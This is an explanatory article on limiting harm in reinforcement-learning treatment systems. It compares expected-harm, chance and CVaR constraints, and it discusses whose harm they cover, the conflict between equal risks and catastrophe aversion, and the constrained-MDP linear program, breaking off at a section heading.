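# Expected-harm, probability and tail-risk limits for automated decisions that affect people

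## Sequential decisions that can harm people and three ways to limit the harm

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system to make a sequence of decisions. The system acts, observes what follows and receives a numerical reward. Over many trials, or from records of decisions that people made, it learns the behaviour that earns the most total reward. Engineers use the method for robots and advertising, and medical researchers have tried it on sepsis, mechanical ventilation, HIV and cancer.

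A system that makes sequential decisions for many people will harm some of them. Drugs have side effects, and the rule with the best average result can still be bad for a particular patient. Designers can set a limit on harm and train the system to maximize reward within it. The limit can apply to the expected harm, the probability of harm, or the average of the worst outcomes. Each type of limit still allows some harm, and the choice among them strongly affects how much harm can fall on a few people and how severe it can be.

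### A system that treats 100,000 people

Imagine a health service that uses one system to recommend treatment to 100,000 people with the same chronic illness. Each person visits a clinic once a month for a year. At every visit, the system recommends whether to keep the dose, raise it, change the drug, or stop treatment.

Small versions of this exist, though the scale of 100,000 is imaginary. *Enhancing Treatment Decisions for Advanced Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* (2025) describes a recommender whose objective is to lengthen the time before a lung cancer progresses. Oncologists can use it experimentally as a web application. According to Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, most work in the field still consists of rules that researchers learned from and evaluated on old hospital records, which falls well short of showing that the rules improve care.

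The usual mathematical description of such a system is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has four main parts:

- The state s is what the system knows about the patient at a visit, such as blood pressure, laboratory results and current drugs.
- The action a is the recommendation.
- The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that a patient in state s who receives action a will be in state s′ at the next visit. The system may know these probabilities or may have to estimate them.
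- The reward r(s, a) is a number for how good the result of that step is, for example a month without symptoms.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on the rest of the patient's history. This is a strong assumption for patients. Zhao describes the state in treatment as an imperfect record of the patient's condition, and a doctor may have chosen last month's drug for a reason they did not record. The reward also needs care, because one that favours short hospital stays can lead the system to send people home too early.

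A policy, written π, is the rule the system follows. It gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each state s. Often a single action has probability 1, but a policy can also choose at random among several actions, so two patients with identical records can receive different prescriptions. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* that once limits apply, the best policy sometimes has to mix actions in this way to meet them exactly.

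Without any limit, training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where E is the expectation when the system follows π, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

### Harm as a separate number

J(π) does not measure harm separately. To limit harm, the designers assign every harmful event a non-negative number, called its harm cost, and add up one person's harm costs over one course of treatment to get a total, C. Suppose they assign 1 to a temporary side effect and 100 to a death. Any limit that adds or averages these numbers will then treat a hundred such side effects and one death as the same amount of harm, so choosing the scale is as much a moral judgement as a technical one.

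C has no discount factor. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) discount costs in the part of their work aimed at finance and marketing. They drop the discount when the limit is there for safety, because a future threat often matters as much as a present one. For example, a death in the eleventh month of treatment should presumably count as much as one in the first.

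Another definition of harm gives different answers. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) say that an action harms a person when the outcome is strictly worse than the same person would have had under a baseline alternative. In their example, four invented patients each face two choices between surgery and medication. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but in half of the cases the patient would have done better on medication. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and lowers that share to a quarter.

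On this definition, a patient who dies under the recommended drug but would also have died under the alternative was not harmed by the choice. An event-based harm cost C still counts 100 for her death. A patient who recovers slowly when the other drug would have cured him quickly was harmed according to Li and colleagues, but he adds nothing to an event-based C. Their definition is closer to what people mean when they blame a decision. However, nobody ever observes both outcomes for one patient, so data of this kind cannot reveal how strongly the two outcomes correlate. The analyst has to assume a correlation to estimate the harm, and Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values. The main reason to base a limit on events is that deaths and side effects appear in a record.

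A designer could subtract some multiple of the harm C from the reward and let the system maximise the difference, instead of keeping the two separate. Kushwaha and colleagues object that someone then has to tune the multiple, and that no multiple chosen in advance guarantees any particular level of safety. Zhao argues that if hard clinical exclusions, the things a doctor must never do, enter only as large negative rewards, an optimiser can violate them when the benefit elsewhere is large enough.

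At the other extreme, the designers could require that a harm never occur. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways to write a safety constraint, three of which require the system to stay within its limit with probability 1. This requirement suits whatever the system controls directly, such as the dose at every visit, and a sensible designer would cap the dose whatever else the limit contains. But if every active treatment carries some small risk of a fatal reaction, the only way to bring that risk to zero is to treat nobody. The limit therefore has to allow some harm, and the designers must decide which feature of the harm to restrict.

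### Three limits on C

Once the policy is fixed, C is a random quantity that depends on which patients come to the clinic, how their bodies respond, and any randomisation in the system. A histogram of C for the 100,000 patients after a year might have a very tall bar at 0, a lower one at 1, some scattered small ones, and perhaps a barely visible one at 100. Each kind of limit caps one feature of this distribution.

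- E[C] ≤ d. The expected harm per person is at most d. An MDP in which the policy maximises reward under a limit of this form is a constrained MDP.
- P(C ≥ x) ≤ δ. The probability that a person's total harm reaches x is at most δ. This is a chance constraint. With x = 100 it limits the probability of death, or of anything that adds up to as much.
- CVaR_α(C) ≤ d. The average harm in the worst share α of outcomes is at most d. CVaR stands for conditional value at risk. With α = 1%, one would line up the 100,000 patients by harm, take the 1,000 who fared worst and average over them.

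The d in the last limit is a separate choice from the d in the first, and would normally be much larger.

The expected-harm limit is the default in research, partly because it has the same mathematical form as the reward and because standard training methods extend to it easily. Zhao warns that it may not be enough in clinical use when violations are rare and severe. This concern draws people to the probability and tail-risk limits.

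CVaR builds on the value at risk, or VaR, which is the level of harm that C exceeds with probability at most α. Limiting VaR is nearly the same as imposing a chance constraint, except that it limits the level of harm at a fixed probability instead of the probability of exceeding a fixed level. CVaR measures how severe the harm is beyond the VaR. For a continuous distribution, it is the average of C over the cases at or above the VaR. Harm to patients takes discrete values, though, such as 0, 1 and 100, and cases with the same value can fall partly inside and partly outside the worst share α.

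Take ten patients. Six have no harm, three have harm 1 and one has harm 5. Let α be 20%, so the worst share is two patients. The VaR is 1, and the average over everyone at or above it is (5 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2. But that is an average over four patients. The worst two have harms 5 and 1, so the CVaR is 3. A general formula deals with this automatically:

CVaR_α(C) = the minimum over ν of { ν + (1/α) · E[(C − ν)⁺] },

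where (C − ν)⁺ is the amount by which C exceeds ν, or zero if it does not. For the ten patients the minimum lies at ν = 1. Only one patient exceeds that, by 4, so the expected excess is 0.4, and 1 + 0.4/0.2 = 3.

Here α is the size of the bad tail, so a smaller α covers only the more extreme outcomes. Much of the literature uses the complement. In the CVaR formula of Chow and colleagues, α is a confidence level, and a value of 0.95 corresponds to α = 5% here. In their chance constraint, α is the level of harm. Confusing these meanings causes real mistakes, so anyone who copies a number from a paper into a limit should check which convention it follows.

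### Where the limits came from

None of the three began as a rule about harm to people.

Chance constraints date from the late 1950s. In *Chance-Constrained Programming*, Charnes and Cooper (1959) sought decision rules for planning over time under uncertainty, and illustrated their method with an industrial example. In *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, Charnes and Cooper (1963) wrote that the method "permits constraint violations up to specified probability limits". The method dealt with sequential decisions from the start, so extending it to MDPs later was a fairly short step.

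*Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) is the standard reference for constrained MDPs. Its controller minimises one quantity while keeping others under their limits, and these quantities are network engineering concerns, namely delays and losses. Kallenberg (2012), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, traces the idea to a chapter on problems with constraints in Derman's 1970 book.

CVaR comes from finance and insurance, where it is also called mean excess loss, mean shortfall or tail VaR. In *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000) introduced a practical way to minimise this existing measure, using the formula above, and remarked that the method would also work outside finance. They first assumed that losses vary continuously, then extended the method to discrete losses, the case that matters for patients, in *Conditional value-at-risk for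 general loss distributions* (2002). Chow and colleagues later developed reinforcement-learning algorithms for MDPs with either a chance constraint or a CVaR limit. One of their test problems was choosing advertisements, where the bad tail was low revenue for the company.

These limits come from finance, where an investor who accepts a small chance of a terrible year also collects the gains of the good years. The 1,000 worst-off patients do not benefit from the recoveries of the other 99,000, at least not once the outcomes are known. The mathematics applies to patients unchanged, but this does not show that the justification does too.

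### Five policies

Five simple policies serve as test cases for the limits. Anyone the table does not list as harmed has C = 0. The table omits reward because all three limits depend only on harm.

| Policy | Who bears the risk, and how | Harm C to a person it strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% of people suffer the harm | 1 (a passing side effect) |
| 2 | Each person independently has a 0.1% risk | 100 (a death) |
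| 3 | Each person independently has a 0.1% risk | 500 (say, a death after long suffering) |
| 4 | A recognisable 1% of people each have a 10% risk; the rest have none | 100 (a death) |
| 5 | Each person has a 0.1% risk, but the harm strikes everyone together or no one | 100 (a death) |

Policy 1 could be a drug that makes one patient in ten feel sick for a day. Policy 2 is a drug with a rare fatal reaction that no test can predict. Policy 3 differs from Policy 2 only in how terrible the reaction is.

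In Policy 4, only the 1,000 patients with a certain marker, such as a gene variant or a failing kidney, are at risk of the fatal reaction, and the system can identify them beforehand from their records. In Policy 5, the risk has a common cause, such as a wrong entry in the dosing table used for every recommendation. There is a 0.1% probability that the entry is wrong and all 100,000 patients die, and otherwise none do.

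## Choosing whose harm the limit covers

Under Policies 2, 4 and 5, a patient picked at random from the 100,000 has a 0.1% chance of dying. A limit on harm to that patient gives the same result for all three policies, whichever formula it uses. But Policy 4 puts a 10% risk on a thousand people whom the system can recognise, and under Policy 5 one wrong number could kill everyone. So the designers have to choose whose harm to count as well as which formula to use.

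They have three main options:

- A pooled limit applies to C for a person drawn at random from everyone the system serves, as in E[C] ≤ d.
- A per-person limit applies to C given z, where z stands for what the system knows about the person. It has to hold for every z, as in E[C | z] ≤ d.
- A total-harm limit applies to T = C₁ + C₂ + … + C_N, the harm to all N people added together.

Expectation, probability and CVaR can each be applied to any of these, which gives nine possible limits. Two of the nine are equivalent. E[T] equals N times E[C] however the risks are distributed among people or correlated, so a cap on expected total harm is the same as a pooled cap on expected harm set at 1/N of the value.

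### Who bears the risk

Since 1% of 10% is 0.1%, a randomly drawn patient under Policy 4 has harm 100 with probability 0.1% and harm 0 otherwise, as under Policy 2. Every pooled limit depends only on that distribution, so it either allows both policies or rules out both.

The example gets worse if the risk falls on fewer people. Suppose 100 patients have a marker that makes the drug certain to kill them, and everyone else is safe. The pooled distribution stays the same, so a health service could satisfy its pooled limit while knowingly giving a lethal drug to 100 patients it could identify in advance. If sparing them reduced reward elsewhere, training under a pooled limit would not lead the system to spare them. The usual constrained MDP takes its expectation over the starting states of everyone who comes in, so its limit is pooled unless the designers specify otherwise.

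A per-person limit of, say, a 1% risk of death allows Policy 2. It forbids Policy 4 only if the system knows which patients have the gene variant. If nobody has tested for the variant, every patient's known risk is 0.1% and Policy 4 passes. After a test, the known risk is 10% for 1,000 patients and zero for the rest, so the policy fails, though the drug and the patients are the same. A carelessly written per-person limit therefore gives the service a reason not to test. The designers can avoid this by listing the measurements that the system must take before it recommends anything.

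They also have to choose when the limit applies. If it applies only at the first visit, in January, the policy can later take a high risk with the few patients whose kidneys start to fail in June, because nobody could tell in January who they would be. The limit could instead apply at every visit, given the patient's current state. But some patients will by then be so ill that no available action keeps their risk under 1%. For them, the limit would have to cap something else, perhaps how much the recommendation raises their risk above that of the safest alternative.

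### How many people are harmed together

Policies 2 and 5 both have 100 expected deaths and give each person the same risk, so neither a pooled nor a per-person limit distinguishes between them. They differ in how many people die together. Under Policy 2 the risks are independent, so the number of deaths stays close to 100, with a standard deviation of about 10. In the worst 0.1% of cases, about 135 people die on average under Policy 2, while all 100,000 die under Policy 5.

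| Policy | Death risk of a random patient | Highest risk the system can recognise | Average deaths in the worst 0.1% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.1% | about 135 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 10% | about 133 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100,000 |

The figure for Policy 4 assumes that the 1,000 risks are independent of one another.

Only a limit on T catches Policy 5, and it must apply to the tail or to the probability of many deaths. To use such a limit, the designers need to estimate how likely shared failures are. Ordinary patient records will rarely be enough, since nothing happens in 999 cases out of 1,000. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, argue that risks which move together are now the rule, and give hurricanes, terrorist attacks and industrial accidents as examples. A single treatment policy used in every clinic seems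 to be another example, because a wrong entry in a shared dosing table affects everyone, whereas the mistakes of doctors who decide separately partly cancel out across patients.

### Why equal risks make large accidents more likely

In the table, Policy 4 places all the risk on 1% of the patients, yet its worst cases are slightly better than those of Policy 2, which shares the risk equally. This is an example of a general conflict that Keeney (1980) described in *Equity and Public Risk*.

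Two people are enough to show it. Ann has a risk of death p + ε and Bob has p − ε, and the two risks are independent. The chance that both die is

(p + ε)(p − ε) = p² − ε²,

and the chance that neither dies is

(1 − p − ε)(1 − p + ε) = (1 − p)² − ε².

If both of them instead face the risk p, the chance of two deaths becomes p² and the chance of none becomes (1 − p)². Each of these chances rises by ε², so the chance of exactly one death falls by 2ε². The expected number of deaths is still 2p. For instance, if Ann's risk was 3% and Bob's 1%, equalising them at 2% raises the chance that both die from 0.03% to 0.04%.

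Suppose a planner judges policies by the expected utility of the number of deaths, with utility u(0) for none, u(1) for one and u(2) for two. Equalising the risks changes expected utility by

ε² · [ u(0) − 2u(1) + u(2) ].

If the planner prefers equal risks, u(0) + u(2) must be greater than 2u(1). But then the planner also prefers an even chance of two deaths or none to one certain death, so the utility function is risk-prone. A catastrophe-averse planner prefers the one certain death, which requires the opposite inequality, so no utility function over the number of deaths can satisfy both preferences.

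Adding more people does not remove the conflict. Bernard and colleagues consider N people whose risks are independent both before and after some risk is shifted from a more exposed person to a less exposed one. They prove that any such shift makes the distribution of deaths more catastrophic, provided the first person remains at least as exposed as the second. By "more catastrophic" they mean that the distribution is more spread out but the expected number of deaths is the same.

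In *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, Linnerooth-Buyer (1993) explains why this result is uncomfortable, using three risks that each have one expected death among 1,000 people. In Risk A, each person has an independent 1 in 1,000 risk of dying. In Risk C, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone dies. In Risk D, two people each face a 50% risk and the rest face none. It seems reasonable to prefer A to D because A is fairer, and A to C because C risks a disaster. According to Linnerooth-Buyer, Keeney's argument rules out holding both preferences. Strictly, it rules out only holding both principles at every scale. A planner whose utility is risk-prone for small numbers of deaths and falls very steeply for large ones could prefer A to both C and D. That planner would still have to specify the number of deaths at which the attitude changes, and it is hard to see what would justify any particular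 number.

### The conflict inside a tail limit

A designer who puts a CVaR limit on total deaths takes a side in this conflict, probably without noticing. Suppose one option causes one certain death, and another exposes each of N people to an independent 1/N risk of death. Both have one expected death. The certain death has a CVaR of 1 at every α, because exactly one person always dies. For the group, when N is large, the chance of no deaths is 36.8%, of one death 36.8%, of two 18.4%, and of three or more 8.0%. At α = 10%, CVaR averages the worst tenth of cases, which are the 8.0% with three or more deaths and another 2.0% with two. That average is about 3.0, so the group's risk is rated worse than the certain death. At α = 1%, the group's CVaR rises to about 4.4.

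Measured across the whole health service, the earlier example, in which the drug is certain to kill 100 patients, results in exactly 100 deaths in the worst 0.1% of cases. Policy 2, which spreads the same expected number of deaths evenly over everyone, results in 135. A limit of 120 would therefore forbid Policy 2 but allow the service to kill 100 patients it can name.

A limit on expected total deaths treats both cases the same, and Keeney points out that this common indicator does not promote equity. A limit on the probability of at least one death is easier to meet in the group case, where that probability is 63% instead of 100%. If the limit is on the probability of at least two deaths, the certain death meets it more easily, because the probability is zero instead of 26%.

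Tail limits on total harm are still reasonable, but using one alone is dangerous. In the worst 0.1% of cases, Policies 2 and 4 differ by two deaths, while Policies 2 and 5 differ by almost 100,000. When a large population faces mostly independent risks, equalizing those risks adds very little to the potential for catastrophe, and shared causes of harm add far more.

### Giving equity its own place

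The conflict arises because Keeney's planner considers only the number of deaths. Sarin (1983), in *Measuring Equity in Public Risk*, reports Broome's objection that Keeney's definition makes the planner indifferent between a policy under which Bob certainly dies and Ann certainly lives, and a fair coin toss to decide which of them dies, since exactly one person dies either way. Most people would call the coin toss fairer, but a utility function over the number of deaths cannot represent that difference.

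Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, split the evaluation into three parts: loss of life, ex ante equity (how evenly the risks fall before the outcome) and ex post equity (how evenly the deaths fall afterwards). A planner can then penalize both large accidents and unequal risks, because each has its own term.

Sarin works through a similar model for two people. Four lotteries each have one expected death:

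1. Both die or both live, with equal chances.
2. A coin toss decides which one dies.
3. Each has an independent 50% risk.
4. The first person certainly dies.

Lotteries 2 and 4 have the same number of deaths and the same inequality afterwards, but in lottery 2 both people start with a 50% risk. In Sarin's model, lottery 2 is never worse than lottery 4, and it is better if the model gives ex ante equity any weight. The ranking of the first three lotteries depends on how much the planner cares about equal outcomes compared with avoiding two deaths.

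Ex post equity is the doubtful part of this scheme. Sarin's index gives its highest score to any outcome in which everyone has the same fate, so the death of both people scores as high as the survival of both. By that index, Policy 5 would be perfectly equitable. A designer writing a limit for patients can reasonably take ex ante equity from these models and leave out ex post equity.

A per-person cap has a similar effect and is simpler. The designers might require that no recognisable patient faces more than a 1% risk of death, and that the average number of deaths in the worst 0.1% of cases is at most 150. Policy 2 meets both conditions, Policy 4 fails the first and Policy 5 fails the second. Keeney's result does not rule this out, because neither condition has to be derived from a single utility function over deaths. Bernard and colleagues observe that risk managers already use limits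 on maximum individual risk and maximum probable loss for these two purposes.

If equity is a separate term among several, enough saved lives elsewhere can outweigh a 10% risk for a few people. A cap prevents this trade, but it does not limit inequality among risks below it. It allows a policy that gives half the patients a 0.9% risk and the other half 0.1%, just as it allows one that gives everybody 0.5%. For rare severe harm, the cap seems safer because the main worry is the person whose risk is very high. A designer who also cares about inequality below the cap can add a term for it to the reward.

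### Changing how the risks move together

Keeney's conflict also depends on the risks being independent. Bernard and colleagues start with two people whose independent risks of death are 4/8 and 2/8, so that both die with probability 1/8. They then equalise the risks at 3/8 each. The distribution of deaths becomes less catastrophic than before if the two people now never die together, and more catastrophic if they always do. Both versions are equally fair before the outcome is known.

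This matters for a system that can randomise. Suppose a drug carries a 10% risk of death for anyone who takes it, and the service needs to give it to 1,000 people. If it chooses them by lot from all 100,000, each person begins with a 0.1% risk, as in Policy 2, but the total number of deaths varies slightly less, as in Policy 4. After the draw, 1,000 known people face a 10% risk, so the policy can meet a per-person limit applied before the draw but exceed the same limit applied afterwards. A lottery would not help in Policy 4, because the risk there comes from the patients' own biology and cannot be moved to anyone else.

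Sarin shows that a planner cannot measure the ex ante equity of a randomised policy by scoring each possible policy separately and averaging the scores. The planner has to use each person's overall risk, including the effect of the randomisation. For example, tossing a coin between "Ann dies" and "Bob dies" gives Ann and Bob equal risks. But each of the two policies on its own is as unequal as possible, so averaging their scores would wrongly rate the coin toss as equally unfair.

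### What people choose in surveys

Keeney's result shows which preferences conflict, but not which ones people have. In *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) asked people whether they would prefer that one member of a group, not yet identified, was certain to die or that every member faced an independent risk of death. In the version that Rheinberger and Treich (2016) describe in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, the group had 100 people, each with a risk of 1 in 100. Of the 118 respondents, 100 chose the certain death. The independent risks carried a 26% chance of two or more deaths, but also a 37% chance that nobody would die.

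Hammerton and his co-authors concluded that most people are catastrophe-averse rather than "equity prone". Their design supports the claim that people are catastrophe-averse better than the claim that they are not equity prone. Because the victim was unidentified, a respondent could assume the victim would be chosen at random, so that everybody faced a 1 in 100 risk under both options. Someone who cares a great deal about equal risks could then choose the certain death without contradicting that concern. A named victim would have more directly tested the conflict between avoiding catastrophe and equalizing risk.

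The result also failed to replicate. Keller and Sarin (1988) asked a similar question in *Equity in Social Risk*, and 42 of 53 people preferred the gamble. In another of their problems, 100 islanders each have a 15% chance of dying from a disease, and there is too little serum to protect them fully. An equal dose for everyone lowers each risk to 10%. A double dose for the 50 northerners lowers their risk to 5% and leaves the 50 southerners at 15%. Ten people are expected to die either way, but 52 of the 53 respondents chose equal doses.

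The serum problem is much better evidence that people want equal risks than that they accept catastrophes. Rheinberger and Treich count it as evidence that people accept catastrophes because equal doses spread out the distribution of deaths. But the standard deviation is 3.00 deaths with equal doses and 2.96 without, a difference hardly anyone would notice or care about. The respondents' answers also support the equal-risk reading, since they nearly always chose the option they called fairer.

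Other studies test attitudes to large accidents more cleanly. When Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people about the London Underground in 1995, only 20% thought 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. In a 2012 Swedish study of road safety, members of the public preferred to prevent frequent single deaths, whereas public administrators split evenly, with about 40% on each side. Of the 19 results in Rheinberger and Treich's table, 13 point towards accepting catastrophes, three point towards avoiding them, and three are mixed.

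A designer should be cautious about reading this as permission for Policy 5. The choices were hypothetical, and most of the problems involved fewer than 1,000 people. Wording also changes the answers. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem about a disease that threatens 600 people, 72% chose the certain option when the question described lives saved, and 78% chose the gamble when it described deaths. The type of hazard may matter too, since one study found strong catastrophe aversion for nuclear accidents and another found none for road accidents. Some respondents in the road study said they would hold a planner responsible for many small accidents but saw a rare large one as chance. That reasoning does not apply to a wrong entry in a dosing table, because someone made that mistake.

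### Saving the most lives

A simpler position avoids this problem by considering only the expected number of deaths. Linnerooth-Buyer quotes Lichtenstein and colleagues, who wrote in 1988 that public decision makers have a moral obligation to save as many lives as possible. On this view, Policies 2, 4 and 5 are equally good.

The argument against catastrophe aversion is strong. If a service accepts 150 expected deaths in separate accidents to avoid 100 expected deaths in a possible disaster, 50 more people die on average because the service gives a life more weight when others are lost with it. Anyone who wants to give large accidents extra weight should be able to say what the extra harm is. This is difficult for moderate death tolls but easier for very large ones. Rheinberger and Treich cite Sunstein's argument that losing 200 million people, about two thirds of the population of the United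 States at the time, would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200. The deaths of all 100,000 patients would presumably also destroy families and towns in a way that 100 scattered deaths would not.

Linnerooth-Buyer objects to the rule itself because almost any public spending could have extended somebody's life instead, so a government that really put the number of lives first would have to drop every programme with a different priority. She also argues that people may reasonably care how a risk comes about and who controls it, which a count of deaths leaves out.

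The life-saving argument is weaker against a per-person cap. Policies 2 and 4 have the same expected deaths, so counting lives gives no reason to prefer Policy 4, and a cap adds no expected deaths when an equally effective policy with lower individual risks exists. The choice is harder when protecting the 1,000 raises the expected number of deaths among everyone else. Whether the 1,000 could reasonably object to being put at such risk is a question for moral theory.

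### Applying CVaR across people

Researchers on fairness in machine learning have found another use for CVaR, as a measure of how unevenly losses fall on groups. Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, first calculate the expected loss in each group and then take the CVaR of those expected losses across the groups. If the worst share α covers everybody, this is the ordinary average. As α shrinks, the measure approaches the expected loss of the worst-off group. (Their own α is a confidence level and runs the other way.)

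This version distinguishes Policy 2 from Policy 4 when groups are weighted by their number of members and α = 1%. Under Policy 2, every group has an expected harm of 0.1% × 100 = 0.1 per person, so the CVaR across groups is 0.1. Under Policy 4, the CVaR across groups is 10, because patients with the marker make up exactly 1% of the population and have an expected harm of 10% × 100 = 10 per person. The pooled CVaR of individual harm is 10 under both policies. However, α must not exceed the share of the population in the group that needs protection. At α = 10%, the average includes nine patients without the marker for each patient with it, so the CVaR across groups under Policy 4 is only 1.

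Groups can also be too fine. Williamson and Menon require that splitting people into more groups should not automatically make the measure smaller. CVaR meets this requirement because finer groups can only raise it or leave it unchanged. But if every person's actual outcome counts as a separate group, the result is the average of the worst individual losses, which is the pooled CVaR again. The measure then no longer distinguishes Policy 2 from Policy 4, so the designers must form the groups from information available before treatment.

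A pooled CVaR limit still gives some protection to groups that nobody has named. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) describes CVaR as the worst-case mean loss for subgroups of a particular size. If the pooled CVaR at α = 1% is at most 10, then no group containing at least 1% of the patients can have an expected harm above 10. With deaths scored at 100, this keeps any such group's risk of death at or below 10%, which Policy 4 just reaches. This guarantee is loose. Lowering that 10% to 1% would require a pooled limit of 1, which would also forbid Policy 2. A limit on named groups can be much stricter about concentrated risk without ruling out a small risk that everyone shares.

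Protecting the worst-off group usually lowers average performance. On a standard dataset for predicting income, with gender as the sensitive attribute, Williamson and Menon found that unfairness and predictive accuracy both fell as they varied α.

### How fine the groups can be

Ideally each patient would have their own limit. In practice the designers must estimate the risk for every group, and as the groups get narrower, they soon contain too few people to do this. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) notes that n yes-or-no attributes define 2ⁿ groups, and that audits in Europe may have to cover several thousand groups.

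Splitting the 100,000 patients by ten attributes makes 1,024 groups with an average of 98 people. Splitting them by seventeen makes more groups than there are patients. Even with ten attributes, the raw death rates would mislead. Under Policy 2, where everyone's risk is 0.1%, about 95 of the 1,024 groups would record at least one death by chance, and one death among 98 people looks like a risk of 1%, ten times the true risk. A real concentration of risk like the one in Policy 4 would stand out, since a group of 98 with a 10% risk would have almost ten deaths on average. A group with a 1% risk would average only one, and more than a third of such groups would record none.

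Several methods allow somewhat finer groups. The sample needed to estimate the largest gap between groups grows exponentially with the number of attributes, so *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) proposes testing the CVaR of the gaps instead. This is more lenient than testing the single worst gap, which is a drawback for patients because the group it misses may be the one with the fatal reaction. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) proposes a different measure of disparity, for which the required sample grows only linearly with the number of attributes.

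Methods that handle noise by ignoring uncertain differences are riskier here. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) counts a group's disparity as zero if its confidence interval includes zero, and otherwise counts only the part that sampling noise cannot explain. This prevents false alarms, but a small group with a truly high risk of death will often have a wide interval, and if that interval includes zero, the method records no disparity. A per-person limit should instead require the upper end of the interval to be below the cap. A group of 98 with no deaths cannot meet that standard for a 1% cap, because its true risk could still be about 3%.

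So the designers should define groups by known medical reasons for a different risk, such as a gene variant or kidney function, before they split patients by every combination of attributes in the record. Splitting by attributes unrelated to the reaction leaves less data for each group and protects nobody. If a plausible risk group is too small to assess, the designers can pool its data with records from other hospitals, or keep its members on the established treatment until there is enough evidence to include them.

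## Limiting expected harm

A limit on expected harm, E[C] ≤ d, is the usual choice because expectations are easy to add. Most of its weaknesses also come from this additivity.

### The constrained MDP in full

Let c(s, a) be the harm cost to expect at one visit when a patient is in state s and the system takes action a. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000 in that state, and a death counts 100, then c(s, a) is 0.01. Over a course of T visits the expected harm is

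E[C] = E[ c(s₀, a₀) + c(s₁, a₁) + … + c(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) ],

and the designers want the policy that maximises J(π) subject to E[C] ≤ d. They can also define several costs, c₁ for side effects and c₂ for deaths, say, and give each its own limit.

Solving this does not require a search through every possible policy. The designers can work out instead what share of the patients should end up where. Write x_t(s, a) for the share of all patients who are in state s at visit t and receive action a, and μ(s) for the share who arrive in state s at the first visit. The problem then becomes:

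maximise Σ γᵗ r(s, a) x_t(s, a), summed over all visits, states and actions, subject to

- Σ_a x₀(s, a) = μ(s) for every state, so that everyone who arrives receives some action;
- Σ_a x_{t+1}(s′, a) = Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) x_t(s, a), so that the patients at one visit are the ones who came from the visit before;
- Σ c(s, a) x_t(s, a) ≤ d, which is the limit on harm;
- x_t(s, a) ≥ 0.

The problem never multiplies one unknown by another, so it is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even when it is large. Division then gives the policy. For example, if 3% of all patients are in some state at visit 4, and 1% of all patients are in that state and receive the new drug, the policy gives the new drug to a third of the patients in that state.

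*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, sets up the same program with discounted frequencies for treatment with no end date. It also proves that for any policy that uses a patient's whole history, there is another that uses only the current state and produces the same frequencies, and therefore the same expected reward and expected harm.

The frequencies do not determine how harm is distributed among patients, though. Suppose half the patients suffer a side effect at the first visit and half at the second. If the two halves are different patients, everyone has C = 1. If they are the same patients, half have C = 2 and the rest have C = 0. The shares x₀ and x₁ are the same in both cases, and so is the expected harm of 1, so the linear program does not distinguish between them.

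### A multiplier on harm

The second standard form, which *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the typical way to solve the problem, moves the limit into the objective:

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of { J(π) − λ (E[C] − d) }.

The expression in braces is the Lagrangian, and λ is the multiplier on harm. The minimum over λ enforces the limit. If a policy's expected harm exceeds d, increasing λ lowers the expression without bound, so the policy cannot be the solution. If its expected harm is less than d, the minimum is at λ = 0, which leaves only the reward. Altman proves in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* that, under suitable conditions, this form and the linear program have the same optimal value.

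Once λ has a fixed value, the problem is an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc, and dynamic programming solves it. This method begins at the last visit, where only the immediate result matters, and works backwards:

V_t(s) = max over a of { γᵗ r(s, a) − λ c(s, a) + Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) V_{t+1}(s′) }.

Under a limit on expected harm, the system needs two things at each visit: the patient's present state and the expected future value of each possible next state. It does not need to track the harm the patient has already suffered, because expected future harm adds to that harm. If the limit is instead on the probability that total harm passes some level, the system must track the total, because a patient already close to that level needs more careful treatment than one far from it.

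The difference affects computing time. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that for more than a decade there had been no algorithm for chance constraints, even an approximate one, whose running time grew only polynomially with the size of the problem. The paper aimed to fill that gap.

Wachi and colleagues note that reward and harm can be added into a single value in this way when both have the same discount factor. Different discount factors cause no difficulty in the equation above, where the number of visits is fixed, because V_t already depends on the visit number. Without an end date, they can cause serious difficulty. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites a 2000 theorem by Feinberg that, with m states and 2m − 1 limits, each with a different discount factor, even finding out whether any policy satisfies all the limits is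 NP-hard. No known method for NP-hard problems stays fast as they grow.

### When the best policy is a lottery

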